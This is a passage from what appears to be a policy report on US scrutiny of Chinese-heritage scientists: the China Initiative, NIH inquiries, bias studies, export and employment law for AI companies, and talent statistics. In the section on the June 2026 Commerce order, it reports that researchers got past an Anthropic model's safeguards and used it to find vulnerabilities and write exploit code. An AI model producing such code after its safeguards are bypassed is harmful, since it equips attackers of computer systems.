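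A jury found Lieber guilty on six counts in December 2021: two for false statements and four involving unreported income and a Chinese bank account. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of house arrest and a $50,000 fine. He has since moved to a post in Shenzhen. The Michigan Star's *DOJ Kills the China Initiative* cites his conviction as a high-profile success. The case did catch someone who lied about a foreign tie, but prosecutors never accused him of giving China secrets.

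All three professors had links to Chinese universities. Unlike the other two, Lieber faced evidence that he had deliberately lied, which investigators could find only by asking him direct questions and checking his answers.

### The National Institutes of Health inquiries

Most of the scientists who lost their jobs over ties to China in these years were never taken to court. In 2018 the NIH began writing to universities about grant holders who might have concealed foreign posts or money. Each university then investigated its employee, knowing that the NIH paid for much of the university's research.

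By June 2020 the NIH had raised concerns about 189 scientists, and 54 had resigned or been fired. *Science* reported in 2023 that the NIH had written to universities about 246 scientists, of whom 103 (42%) had lost their jobs. About 81% of the 246 identified as Asian, and 91% of the collaborations in question were with China. *China Initiative Still Haunted*, an analysis of biomedical publications, counts 651 allegations received by the NIH, many more than it pursued, and says that the agency could provide no figures on the citizenship or national origin of the people concerned.

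Nobody can say how many of the 103 deserved to lose their jobs. Some had run a second laboratory in China on undeclared money, which most employers would consider serious. But a resignation under pressure is weak evidence of misconduct, and universities rarely published their findings. The National Association of Scholars' *Cracking Down on Illegal Ties to China* reports that Yale put a professor on paid leave in 2022 after the NIH supplied information that seemed to contradict his earlier answers. The university was still investigating him at the time.

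Randy Katz, formerly the head of research at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a case in another commentary published with Kim's study. A federal agency, which he does not name, suspected one of his professors of holding a significant post at a Chinese institute. The professor had first drawn attention by writing many papers with Chinese colleagues. Katz searched and found only the papers. The agency then sent him images of web pages he had been unable to open, which suggested a post that Katz thought was honorary. He concluded that the professor's Chinese work did not duplicate anything American taxpayers had funded. The agency was not convinced, and the professor agreed not to apply for its grants for a while.

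### Did prosecutors set a lower bar?

MIT Technology Review found that 130 of the 148 individuals charged under the Initiative, or 88%, were of Chinese heritage. That share alone proves little about bias, because people who steal for China may well be mostly of Chinese heritage too. Two statistical studies tried to learn more from how cases ended.

Andrew Kim, a lawyer, carried out a study with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. They collected the Economic Espionage Act cases they could find in the federal courts' database. The database does not record ethnicity, so they inferred it from defendants' names. They counted a defendant as possibly innocent if a court acquitted them, if prosecutors dropped every charge, or if the only conviction was for an offence such as lying to investigators.

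Fang and Li (2021), in *Red Scare?*, added cases from press releases and used a narrower definition of failure. Their defendants include 35 companies.

| | Kim and the Committee of 100 | Fang and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1996 to 2020 | November 1996 to June 2021 |
| Cases | 190 | 253 |
| Defendants | 276 | 419 |
| What counts as a failed case | Acquittal, all charges dropped, or conviction only for false statements and similar offences | Acquittal or dismissal |
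| Failure rate, Chinese names | 25% | 30.3% |
| Failure rate, comparison group | 11% (Western names) | 18.1% (all other defendants) |

Fang and Li's percentages cover the 314 defendants whose cases had ended. If ethnicity made no difference, a gap at least as wide as theirs would appear by chance in about 2 of every 100 samples. The true rate is probably higher, because defendants in the same case often have the same outcome.

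Their method is called an outcome test. If prosecutors charge most people only when they are fairly sure of winning, but charge people with Chinese names on weaker evidence, a larger share of the cases against people with Chinese names should fail. The test is useful because it doesn't require knowing how many people in each group steal. If people of Chinese descent stole more often and prosecutors treated everyone alike, there would be more cases against them, but those cases need not be weaker.

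Fang and Li support this with a model that other economists developed for police searches of cars. A prosecutor gains 1 from a conviction and loses *t*, a number between 0 and 1, by bringing a case. If a suspect is guilty with probability *p*, the prosecutor gains *p − t* on average by charging them. If *p* were higher than *t* for some group, prosecutors would charge every suspect in it, and fewer members would risk stealing. If *p* were lower, prosecutors would charge nobody, and more would steal. So *p* ends up equal to *t*. Each group's conviction rate then equals the lowest probability of guilt at which prosecutors will charge its members, so a lower conviction rate means that prosecutors apply a lower threshold to that group.

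The model assumes that potential thieves know how likely prosecution is and adjust to it, which is a strong assumption about, for example, an engineer copying files before a new job. Without it, average failure rates can differ between groups even when prosecutors apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose prosecutors charge anyone who has at least a 70% chance of being convicted. If every defendant with a Chinese name has exactly a 70% chance, 30% of their cases will fail. If half of the other defendants have a 70% chance and half have a 94% chance, only 18% of their cases will fail. These rates are close to those Fang and Li found. A fair test would compare only the weakest cases that prosecutors were willing to bring against each group.

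Fang and Li tried to do this by repeating the test on borderline cases. They included cases in which some defendants were convicted and others cleared, and defendants who were guilty only of false statements or received only probation. Defendants with Chinese names were still 12 percentage points more likely to have their cases fail. The test helps, but Fang and Li had to identify borderline cases by their outcomes, which don't always reflect the strength of the evidence. For example, a thief caught on video might get probation because the stolen secret was worth little.

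### Other explanations for the failed cases

As Kim (2018) acknowledges in *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a dropped case does not prove that the defendant was innocent. A judge may exclude key evidence, and in a spying case the government may drop the charges rather than reveal how it got its information. But some of the people cleared had plainly done nothing wrong. In 2015 a dozen armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, on charges of sending China the design of a secret device. According to Kim, the design was for a different device, which was patented and open to anyone, and prosecutors dropped the case.

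Defendants who fled are a bigger problem for the comparison. In Fang and Li's data, 24 defendants with Chinese names and nine others were fugitives, and the failure rates exclude them. If courts would have convicted all 33, the rates would be 24% and 17%, a gap that chance could easily explain. Fang and Li reply that innocent people may also flee if they expect unfair treatment. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee, stayed in China for years after her indictment in 2008, and a jury acquitted her on all charges when she stood trial in 2014.

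Names are only a rough guide to ethnicity, since people can get a surname through marriage or adoption, and some surnames, like Lee, are used in several countries. Both studies looked up ambiguous names. The remaining mistakes probably matter little, because randomly putting people in the wrong group would usually make a gap look smaller.

Defendants' citizenship is harder to establish. Kim assumed defendants were American unless an indictment or press release indicated otherwise, and classed 51% of those of Chinese descent as citizens. Fang and Li read more of the court papers and put the figure at 36%. Kim's best-known finding is that as many as one in three Asian Americans charged under the act may have been falsely accused, but the people counted as Asian Americans probably include some foreigners. Fang and Li's comparison is more reliable. They found no significant difference in how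 often cases failed against Chinese Americans and against Chinese nationals, so citizenship doesn't seem to have protected people from weak charges.

The studies also have trouble separating the effect of a defendant's ethnicity from that of the country that stood to gain. Prosecutors accused 137 of Fang and Li's 159 defendants with Chinese names of stealing for China's benefit, but only 17 defendants with Western names. Prosecutors who cared more about theft for China might accept weaker evidence in all such cases, whatever the defendant's name. Fang and Li say that the department may have pursued these cases harder to deter others. That would be a policy about China rather than prejudice against people of Chinese descent, though an innocent Chinese defendant might see little difference.

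Fang and Li looked for further evidence in share prices, matching 117 companies that were victims of alleged theft with similar companies in the same industries. In the 20 days around the filing of a case, the victims' shares fell about 4% relative to those of the matched companies when no defendant was Chinese, but only 2% when one was. Fang and Li think investors expected the cases against Chinese defendants to fail, but investors may instead have thought the secrets in those cases were worth less. Fang and Li also found that victims' shares rose by 18.8% when a case was dismissed. That is far too much to be the reversal of a 2% to 4% fall, so something other than news of the case was probably moving these prices.

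There is fairly good evidence that cases against people with Chinese names failed more often, but weaker evidence about why. Neither study directly tests the China Initiative, since most of the cases predate it. The data do not include Chen, Hu and Lieber because prosecutors did not charge them under the Economic Espionage Act.

Kim also found that the Justice Department issued press releases about 83% of defendants with Chinese names, compared with 51% of those with Western names. A list of spies compiled from press releases will therefore overstate the Chinese share.

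### Why the Initiative closed, and who wants it back

Hundreds of professors signed a letter asking the attorney general to end the Initiative. Ziemnick writes in *Department of Justice Announces the End of the China Initiative* that President Biden had been under pressure to end it since before he took office. Matthew Olsen, the new head of the Justice Department's national security division, reviewed the programme and closed it on February 23, 2022.

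Olsen (2022), in *Countering Nation-State Threats*, believed genuine security concerns had driven prosecutors and did not accuse them of prejudice. But he thought grouping cases under China's name had created a harmful impression that the Justice Department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China, and that the grant-fraud cases were frightening scientists. He replaced the Initiative with a strategy covering several hostile countries. In academic cases, his division would now check the evidence that the researcher had meant to deceive, that the omission mattered, and that it had some connection to national or economic security. Researchers who corrected their own past omissions would be less likely to face charges.

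Supporters of the Initiative can point to much stronger cases than those against the professors. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation, and he later received 20 years in prison. The department counted this as an Initiative case, but Belgian police had arrested Xu seven months before the programme began, so prosecutors could presumably have convicted him without it.

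The Michigan Star accused the department of giving in to a Chinese-American group that it said had links to the Communist Party. Even if the group had such links, they would not strengthen the case against Hu.

Another defence is that prosecutions deter people. Lelling said in 2020 that the NIH's letters had frightened researchers and that "you want a little bit of fear out there". Universities did start to take disclosure more seriously. By the end of 2021, though, Lelling had left government and was urging the department to shut down parts of the Initiative because it was needlessly discouraging collaboration.

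The House of Representatives voted in September 2024 to bring back a similar programme, but the Senate did not act. A year later the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package and, in the accompanying report, instructed the Justice Department to restore the Initiative's policies. Representative Tom Cole defended the instruction as necessary to counter China (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). More than 80 organisations opposed it (Stop AAPI Hate, *Coalition of Over 80 Asian American Advocacy Organizations*), as did over 1,000 professors, researchers and others (Asian American Scholar Forum, 2026, *Community Victory*). Congress removed the instruction in January 2026.

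Some lawyers think the programme has returned anyway. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends researchers, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reports that Fisher had seen a large increase in federal and state investigations, most of which had not led to charges. Some of his clients had their homes searched or were stopped at the border. Samson (2026), in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, reports that Clay Zhu, another lawyer on the panel, said the authorities now preferred civil enforcement, which is less visible.

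Defence lawyers see only their own clients' cases, and no public count exists to check their impressions against. Some of the new cases have also held up in court. Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, pleaded guilty in April to smuggling *E. coli* samples, and the government deported him after four months in detention. But if Zhu is right, future studies like Kim's or Fang and Li's will have much less data, because investigations that never reach a criminal court produce no acquittals to count.

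### Does screening for ties lead to this?

Opponents of affiliation rules can cite the China Initiative as evidence that such rules lead to targeting people by heritage. Officials said they were looking for ties to the Chinese state, but nearly nine in ten of the people they charged were of Chinese heritage.

Part of this disparity would arise under any rule about ties to China, however fairly officials applied it. Suppose a hypothetical university has 1,000 scientists, 100 of them of Chinese descent. Twenty of the 100 have a post or grant in China, as do nine of the other 900. A reviewer who never sees a name and flags every such tie will flag 29 people, and 20 of them, or 69%, will be of Chinese descent. People who speak Chinese and trained in China are more likely to work with Chinese universities, and China aims its talent programmes largely at them.

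Being flagged is different from being falsely accused, however, and the false accusations seem to have had more to do with how officials ran the Initiative. A call to the Energy Department before the arrest could have ended Chen's case. The agent who investigated Hu started from a false claim about the Chinese army, and when that led nowhere, prosecutors looked for something else to charge him with. Officials also treated many ties as possible crimes, although universities had known about or even encouraged them and the forms did not always make clear what to list. Officials can ask researchers who pays them without doing any of this.

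Focusing on a single country falls somewhere between screening for state affiliation and screening by nationality. If investigators had looked as hard for undeclared posts in Germany or Israel, they would presumably have found some, and more of the people under suspicion would have had non-Chinese backgrounds. Asking all employees about all outside work avoids only part of the problem, because an employer that worries most about China will still ask people of Chinese descent more follow-up questions.

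A nationality rule would not have applied to any of the three professors, since Chen and Lieber are American and Hu is Canadian. It would exclude innocent Chinese nationals by design, though its supporters could fairly say that a clear rule about passports gives officials less room to pursue citizens on a hunch.

Chen and Hu cleared their names because prosecutors had to prove a crime in court. The scientists whom the NIH reported to their universities did not have that protection, and an applicant to an AI company has even fewer protections than they did. If the company holds an omission on a form against someone like Chen, it probably won't ask the Energy Department whether the information was required.

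## What the law allows an employer to do

An AI company can reject an applicant without proving a crime, but the law limits the reasons it can use. Export rules require American employers to find out the nationality of some of their staff, and anti-discrimination law limits how they can use that information.

### What export rules ask about nationality

When someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats it as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. The Commerce Department's rules mainly cover civilian technology that also has military uses, and they exempt published research. A conversation or a look at a piece of equipment can count as a release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). An employer needs a licence only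 if it would need one to send the same technology to the person's country, so it may need a licence to show a design to a Chinese engineer but not to a British one.

"Foreign person" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It excludes permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum, as well as American citizens. A Chinese national with a green card or a Uyghur programmer who has received asylum can therefore see the same controlled technology as an American citizen.

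For everyone else, the Commerce Department looks at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If an engineer from Wuhan became a Canadian citizen before taking a job in California on a work visa, her employer would follow the rules for Canada.

Whether a licence is needed depends on the person's nationality, but the department also reviews the person's background. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé that lists their birthplace, education, jobs, publications and military service, and explains any gaps. The stated policy is to approve the licence if the employer accepts the conditions and there is no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach the wrong users. In effect, this is an affiliation screen that applies only to certain nationalities. The licence requirement ends when the person gets a green card, even if their ties to China have not changed.

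Current ties can also create a licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* give the example of an Indian engineer who once worked for an organisation on the Entity List. An American company can employ him under the ordinary rules for Indian nationals. But if he is only on sabbatical, sharing technology with him counts as sharing it with the organisation. The company then needs a licence even for technology that it could otherwise send to India without one.

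The State Department's arms-export rules are stricter. They cover technical data about weapons and other military equipment, and they count every citizenship a foreign person has ever held, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. Under these rules, the engineer who became Canadian still counts as Chinese as well. The department's policy is to deny licences for China, Iran, North Korea and some other countries.

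The policy towards China began as punishment for the army's crushing of the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales and export licences, and Congress then wrote sanctions into law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. A president can lift the suspension for a particular item in the national interest, as one White House notice did for a machine that detects gene mutations in cancer patients. An employer who wants to show missile data to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, however, has almost no chance of getting a licence.

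Neither set of rules clearly covers ordinary work on an AI model. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published controls on the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A company therefore can't normally say that export law requires it to keep Chinese nationals away from its weights.

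A model's answers are harder to classify. Just Security points out that someone testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities might get it to produce controlled weapons information, and that the company may not know beforehand which department's rules would apply. It suggests excluding Chinese nationals who are foreign persons from tests designed to draw out such information, including some on biological and nuclear weapons, while letting them use the model for other work.

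### What anti-discrimination law protects

The main federal law on citizenship in hiring is section 274B of the Immigration and Nationality Act. It bars employers with more than three staff from refusing to hire or firing a "protected individual" because of their citizenship status. The term covers citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. It excludes people on temporary visas, including many of the foreign researchers an AI company might want to hire.

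Some permanent residents are unprotected too. The text in the Justice Department's *INA* (2007) excludes those who do not apply for American citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which usually happens five years after getting a green card. The colleague who came to California at the age of four and never naturalised is probably excluded, so section 274B would no longer stop an employer from rejecting him for not being a citizen, even though export rules still treat him like an American.

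The act has two important exceptions. An employer can discriminate by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. So a defence contractor can insist on American citizens for jobs that need a security clearance, and a national laboratory can apply a nationality bar that Congress has imposed. An employer can also prefer a citizen to an equally qualified foreigner, but this exception does not justify rejecting a foreign researcher who is better qualified.

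Section 274B mentions hiring, recruitment and dismissal. It does not expressly forbid an employer from hiring a permanent resident and then keeping them off a particular project. Other laws cover restrictions of this kind.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars most private employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by race or national origin in hiring, pay, assignments and other conditions of work. National origin means roughly where a person or their ancestors came from. Title VII does not mention citizenship, and in 1973 the Supreme Court allowed a Texas clothing manufacturer to refuse a Mexican citizen under a policy of hiring only Americans. Most of the manufacturer's workers in the same division were of Mexican descent, which made it hard to argue that the policy was aimed at people of Mexican origin. But a citizenship rule breaks Title VII if its purpose or effect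 is to discriminate by national origin.

Title VII's national-security exception lets an employer turn someone away from a job or a site only if they have not met a security requirement that the government imposes under a statute or executive order. An engineer who cannot get a required clearance has no claim against the company. But the exception does not cover a company that decides for itself that Chinese-born engineers are too risky, even if its fears are sincere. NSPM-11's offer of help with vetting doesn't seem to change this, because it is voluntary and sets no security requirement.

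A researcher on a work visa might also have a claim against a company in California, but not against one in Texas, under a civil rights law from 1866. The law, now known as section 1981, gives everyone in the country the same right to make contracts as white citizens. The federal appeals court that covers California reads it as banning discrimination by citizenship, and in 2024 let an American programmer sue Meta for allegedly preferring visa holders. The appeals court that covers Texas has refused to apply the law to private discrimination against foreigners.

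### Employers who went too far

The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) says that the export rules contain no hiring requirements. The rules determine when a company needs a licence to share something. Many employers have read them as a reason to hire only Americans, but an employer who uses them to limit jobs to citizens may be breaking the law.

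Several employers have paid penalties for this mistake:

- Clifford Chance, a law firm, paid $132,000 in 2018 after it allowed only American citizens to work on a document review covered by the arms-export rules.
- Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 in 2019 over job advertisements that required a particular citizenship status.
- Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $37,008 in 2021 after it reserved 12 mechanics' jobs in Florida for citizens.
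- General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023. It had made permanent residents show a foreign passport before they could start work, and the National Law Review reports that it had to stop doing so and retrain its staff.

The four penalties total about $579,000, a small sum for a company worried about losing a model worth billions. All four employers put obstacles in the way of people whom the export rules treat like Americans. None of the cases establishes that a company must hire a Chinese national on a work visa.

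The largest dispute ended without a ruling on whether the employer had broken the law. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, accusing it of discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying, and of using export law as an excuse not to hire them. SpaceX denied the accusations. A judge in Texas halted the case over how the department appoints the judges who hear such complaints, and the department dropped it in February 2025.

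An employer can still ask about citizenship if it has a proper reason. A lawyer once asked the Justice Department (2016) about a form that asked applicants whether they were citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum, and asked everyone else for their nationality. The department thought an employer could probably use the answers to work out whether it needed a licence, but warned against using them to reject people. It also worried that the question about nationality would lead recruiters to make assumptions about applicants' eligibility. (The form had left out American nationals who aren't citizens, such as most people born in American Samoa, so even a careful lawyer had not got the categories quite right.)

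Since then the government's priorities have changed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, added references to "American workers" to its web page on national origin and removed a section about citizenship discrimination, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Proskauer, another law firm, noted at the time that the commission's fuller guidance from 2016 remained in effect. Officials may now be less interested in a rejected Chinese engineer's case, but the engineer can still sue because the statutes are the same.

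### Three candidates for one job

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco is hiring someone to handle its model weights. The job needs no clearance, and no government contract restricts who can do it. Three equally qualified candidates apply, all born in China. One is a Chinese national on a work visa, one is a Chinese national who got a green card two years ago, and one is a naturalised American.

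| Question | Work visa | Green card | Naturalised citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company need a licence to share technology that is controlled for China? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the Immigration and Nationality Act protect the candidate from rejection over citizenship? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does Title VII protect the candidate from rejection over national origin? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company cannot lawfully refuse the naturalised citizen because she was born in China. It can ask about foreign jobs, money and contracts if it asks every applicant for the job, and it can reject her for lying about them. It is less clear whether it can reject her because her parents live in Wuhan. A clearance judge can reject her for that reason under government rules, but a private company would have to persuade a court that it was not using her parents as a proxy for her national origin.

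The company can't refuse the permanent resident for being a Chinese citizen either. If an American candidate were equally good, it could choose the American for being a U.S. citizen. But a policy of never considering permanent residents would break the law, much as the policies of Clifford Chance and Aerojet Rocketdyne did.

The candidate on a work visa is the easiest to refuse. If the job involved missile data, the company could not lawfully show him the data without a licence, which it would almost certainly not get. If he needed a Commerce Department licence, the company could apply for one but would have to keep him away from the controlled work in the meantime. Work on the weights alone would probably not require a licence, so the company would have to rely on his lack of protection under the Immigration and Nationality Act, and he could still sue under section 1981.

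If the company hires nobody on a temporary visa, it treats Canadians and Chinese nationals alike, and the policy looks like one about immigration status. Hiring Canadians on visas but refusing Chinese nationals looks much more like national-origin discrimination. A rule that excludes only Chinese visa holders may therefore carry more legal risk than one that excludes all visa holders, but the broader rule does more damage because it turns away people whom nobody suspects.

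The citizens-only hiring that Palmer Luckey and Shaun Maguire favour would be unlawful for most jobs at a private company, because it excludes permanent residents. A company could instead hire only people whom the export rules do not count as foreign persons. That would be safer under the Immigration and Nationality Act, but it would admit Chinese nationals with green cards, and it would have admitted Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI.

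If a company answered the April letter from Senators Grassley and Banks by listing jobs too sensitive for any Chinese national, the next permanent resident it rejected could use that list as evidence against it.

An affiliation rule is easier to defend because people of any nationality can have a contract with a Chinese ministry. It becomes riskier if the company counts weak ties. Rejecting everyone with a degree from one of the Seven Sons would mostly exclude people from China, and Title VII allows lawsuits over a neutral rule with unequal effects unless the employer can show a business need for it. President Trump told agencies in 2025 to give such cases low priority, but individuals can still bring them. Checking everyone the same way carries the least legal risk, provided the company does not judge the same answer more harshly when it comes from someone born in China.

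### The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

The government can change what an employer may do at short notice by imposing a new export control. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either version.

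Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as covering "any foreign national", including the company's own employees. Fortune (2026) referred to the company's non-citizen employees. But Mayer Brown describes the letter as applying to foreign persons, a term that excludes green card holders under the department's own definition. A company with only a few hours to comply might reasonably cut off too many people.

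Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationalities. Its foreign staff lost access to models that some of them had presumably helped build.

The government's concern, which had little to do with Anthropic's staff, arose because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

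Mayer Brown considers the order unprecedented in several ways. The Commerce Department relied partly on a power to stop technology from reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied the licence requirement to foreigners from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let it control remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order went beyond what the law allows.

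On June 26 a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown, the letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees were therefore formally allowed to use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which the company had made safe enough for the public.

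The department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. In the meantime it had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases.

The new filter works the same way for users of every nationality. If Anthropic had been able to keep the models on for Americans, the original restriction would have let an American criminal use the technique while stopping a Canadian nurse from using Fable 5 to write a letter. Nationality was a poor measure of who might misuse the model, and the company could not check it.

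This is weaker evidence against a nationality rule for employees. An employer can check its staff's immigration status much more easily than an internet company can check that of millions of users, and a rule for the 100 people who can reach the weights would not shut down a product. But the order shows what can happen when officials worried about a few countries write a rule for all foreigners. It stopped Canadian and British employees from doing their jobs, and the department had to exempt them two weeks later.

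Something similar could happen again. According to a report in The Information cited by Just Security, administration officials had considered barring foreign employees of AI companies from the most advanced models, and the idea was left out of a June executive order only after the industry objected. In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats asked the administration how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees who pose no real risk (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig has advised AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

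### California's law on background reports

Anti-discrimination law mainly limits nationality rules. A different law affects affiliation rules in California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. When an employer uses an outside firm to investigate a candidate, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to disclose the inquiry, get the candidate's written permission, and let the candidate request the report.

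If an investigator finds signs that an applicant has a secret contract with a Chinese institute, and the applicant can read the report, he learns what the company knows and perhaps how it found out. He can then pass this on to whoever recruited him. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. He said a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared" with a candidate.

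The disclosure requirements may be less of an obstacle than they seem. They do not apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing, so the law interferes more with routine checks on applicants than with an inquiry into an employee who has downloaded 500 files. Most of them also do not apply if the company's own staff do the research, although the staff must usually hand over any public records they collect. A large AI company with its own counterintelligence team can do this research in-house more easily than a start-up can.

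The right to see a report also protects innocent people. If an investigator confuses one Wei Zhang with another, the applicant is most likely to notice.

Just Security proposes two ways around the law. The government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access, which neither the company nor the applicant could check. Or Congress could override the state's procedural requirements for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave them in place for everyone else. The applicants who lost the right would then be those with the most valuable jobs at stake. Congress could reduce the harm by requiring companies to give rejected candidates at least a summary of the report and letting an independent reviewer see the full version, but Just Security does not propose this.

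### The Dutch rulings on Iranian students

American law restricts private employers more than it restricts the federal government, which can treat foreigners differently based on nationality in its export rules and at its own laboratories. Dutch courts have held their government to a stricter standard.

In 2006 the United Nations Security Council told member states to prevent Iranian nationals from receiving specialised training that could help Iran's nuclear programme. The Netherlands had a particular reason to worry, because the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had taken uranium enrichment secrets from a Dutch company in the 1970s. In 2008 the Dutch government banned Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and courses. The ban allowed exemptions, but it also covered Dutch citizens with Iranian nationality, many of whom cannot give up that nationality in practice.

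A group of Iranian and Iranian-Dutch students and academics sued. A court in The Hague ruled in their favour in 2010, an appeal court agreed in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in December 2012. The courts accepted that keeping nuclear knowledge from Iran was a legitimate aim. But they found that the government had not shown it needed to single out all Iranian nationals, and that the UN resolution had left it free to choose other means.

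After the rulings, Dutch officials could still screen individual students by examining what they wanted to study and whom they might be working for. The Dutch courts were judging a government under human rights treaties, so their reasoning does not bind an American employer or Congress. American courts usually give Congress wide latitude in how it treats foreigners, so the bar Cotton wants for all 17 national laboratories would probably survive a legal challenge if Congress passed it.

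## What restrictions cost in talent and research

If AI companies stopped hiring Chinese nationals, or Congress barred them from all 17 national laboratories, China might learn fewer secrets, but the United States would lose the work of the people excluded. The size of that loss depends on how many of its researchers come from China and how easily others could replace them.

### Where AI researchers come from

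Much of the evidence comes from the authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that belonged to the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced the careers of authors from 2019 and 2022. After it closed, the Carnegie Endowment did the same for more than 10,000 authors from 2025. Both treat the country where someone took their first degree as their country of origin. The 2019 figures below are from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, and the later ones are from Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

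| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Share of the Chinese-educated who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

More of these authors now work in China than in the United States. But the conference accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so the number of authors working in the United States almost certainly rose even as their share fell. Accepting more papers also makes the authors a less select group. The leading American companies keep much of their best work secret, which may make China look stronger in these figures than it is.

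Only 13% of the 2025 authors took their first degree in the United States, and 89% of those work there. They make up about a third of the authors working in the country (0.13 × 0.89 ÷ 0.34), so roughly two-thirds took their first degree abroad. In 2022, people educated in China made up 38% of the top researchers in the United States, slightly more than those educated in America, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. The Carnegie Endowment found that this share had risen by four percentage points by 2025.

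Similarly, CSET estimated in 2023 that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, with China the most common place of origin.

Two other often-cited figures are unreliable. Just Security credits MacroPolo with finding that 38% of authors at recent conferences studied in China and that 72% of China-educated researchers work in the United States. Both figures appear on *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a page under MacroPolo's name labelled version 3.0. But MacroPolo had already announced, in a notice on its *Regional Dives*, that it was closing and would publish nothing new on its site, so it is unclear who produced version 3.0. The last edition known to be genuine, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), put China's share of top researchers at 47% in 2022. In MacroPolo's genuine data, 38% was the Chinese share of researchers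 working in America. The 72% cannot be right if 69% of China-educated researchers work in China, and it exceeds even the 56% who were at American institutions in 2019.

Data on individual companies are scarce. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Washington Post* article by Damien Ma of Carnegie China, reports two figures. *The Economist* found that 15% of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, and a leaked list suggested that half of the first members of Meta's Superintelligence Lab came from China.

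None of these figures shows how many researchers are Chinese nationals, since many who studied in China have become American citizens. The numbers that Senators Grassley and Banks requested from nine AI companies in April would be a much better guide to the loss of talent and research under such a rule.

### Whether scrutiny drove scientists away

The China Initiative and the NIH's inquiries suggest how scientists react to suspicion. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) searched a database of scientific papers for authors with Chinese surnames who had started their careers in the United States, and counted them as leaving when their later papers gave only a foreign employer. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of the version published in 2023, reports that departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, including a 75% increase after the Initiative began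 in 2018. Two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China, compared with about half in 2010.

But departures were already rising quickly. Adding up the fields in an earlier draft of the study gives 715 moves to China in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. Moves grew 49% in the three years before the Initiative took effect and 40% in the three years after. The study also has no comparison group, such as Indian scientists in America, so it cannot separate the effect of fear of investigation from the effects of the pandemic or the larger budgets and better jobs China was offering.

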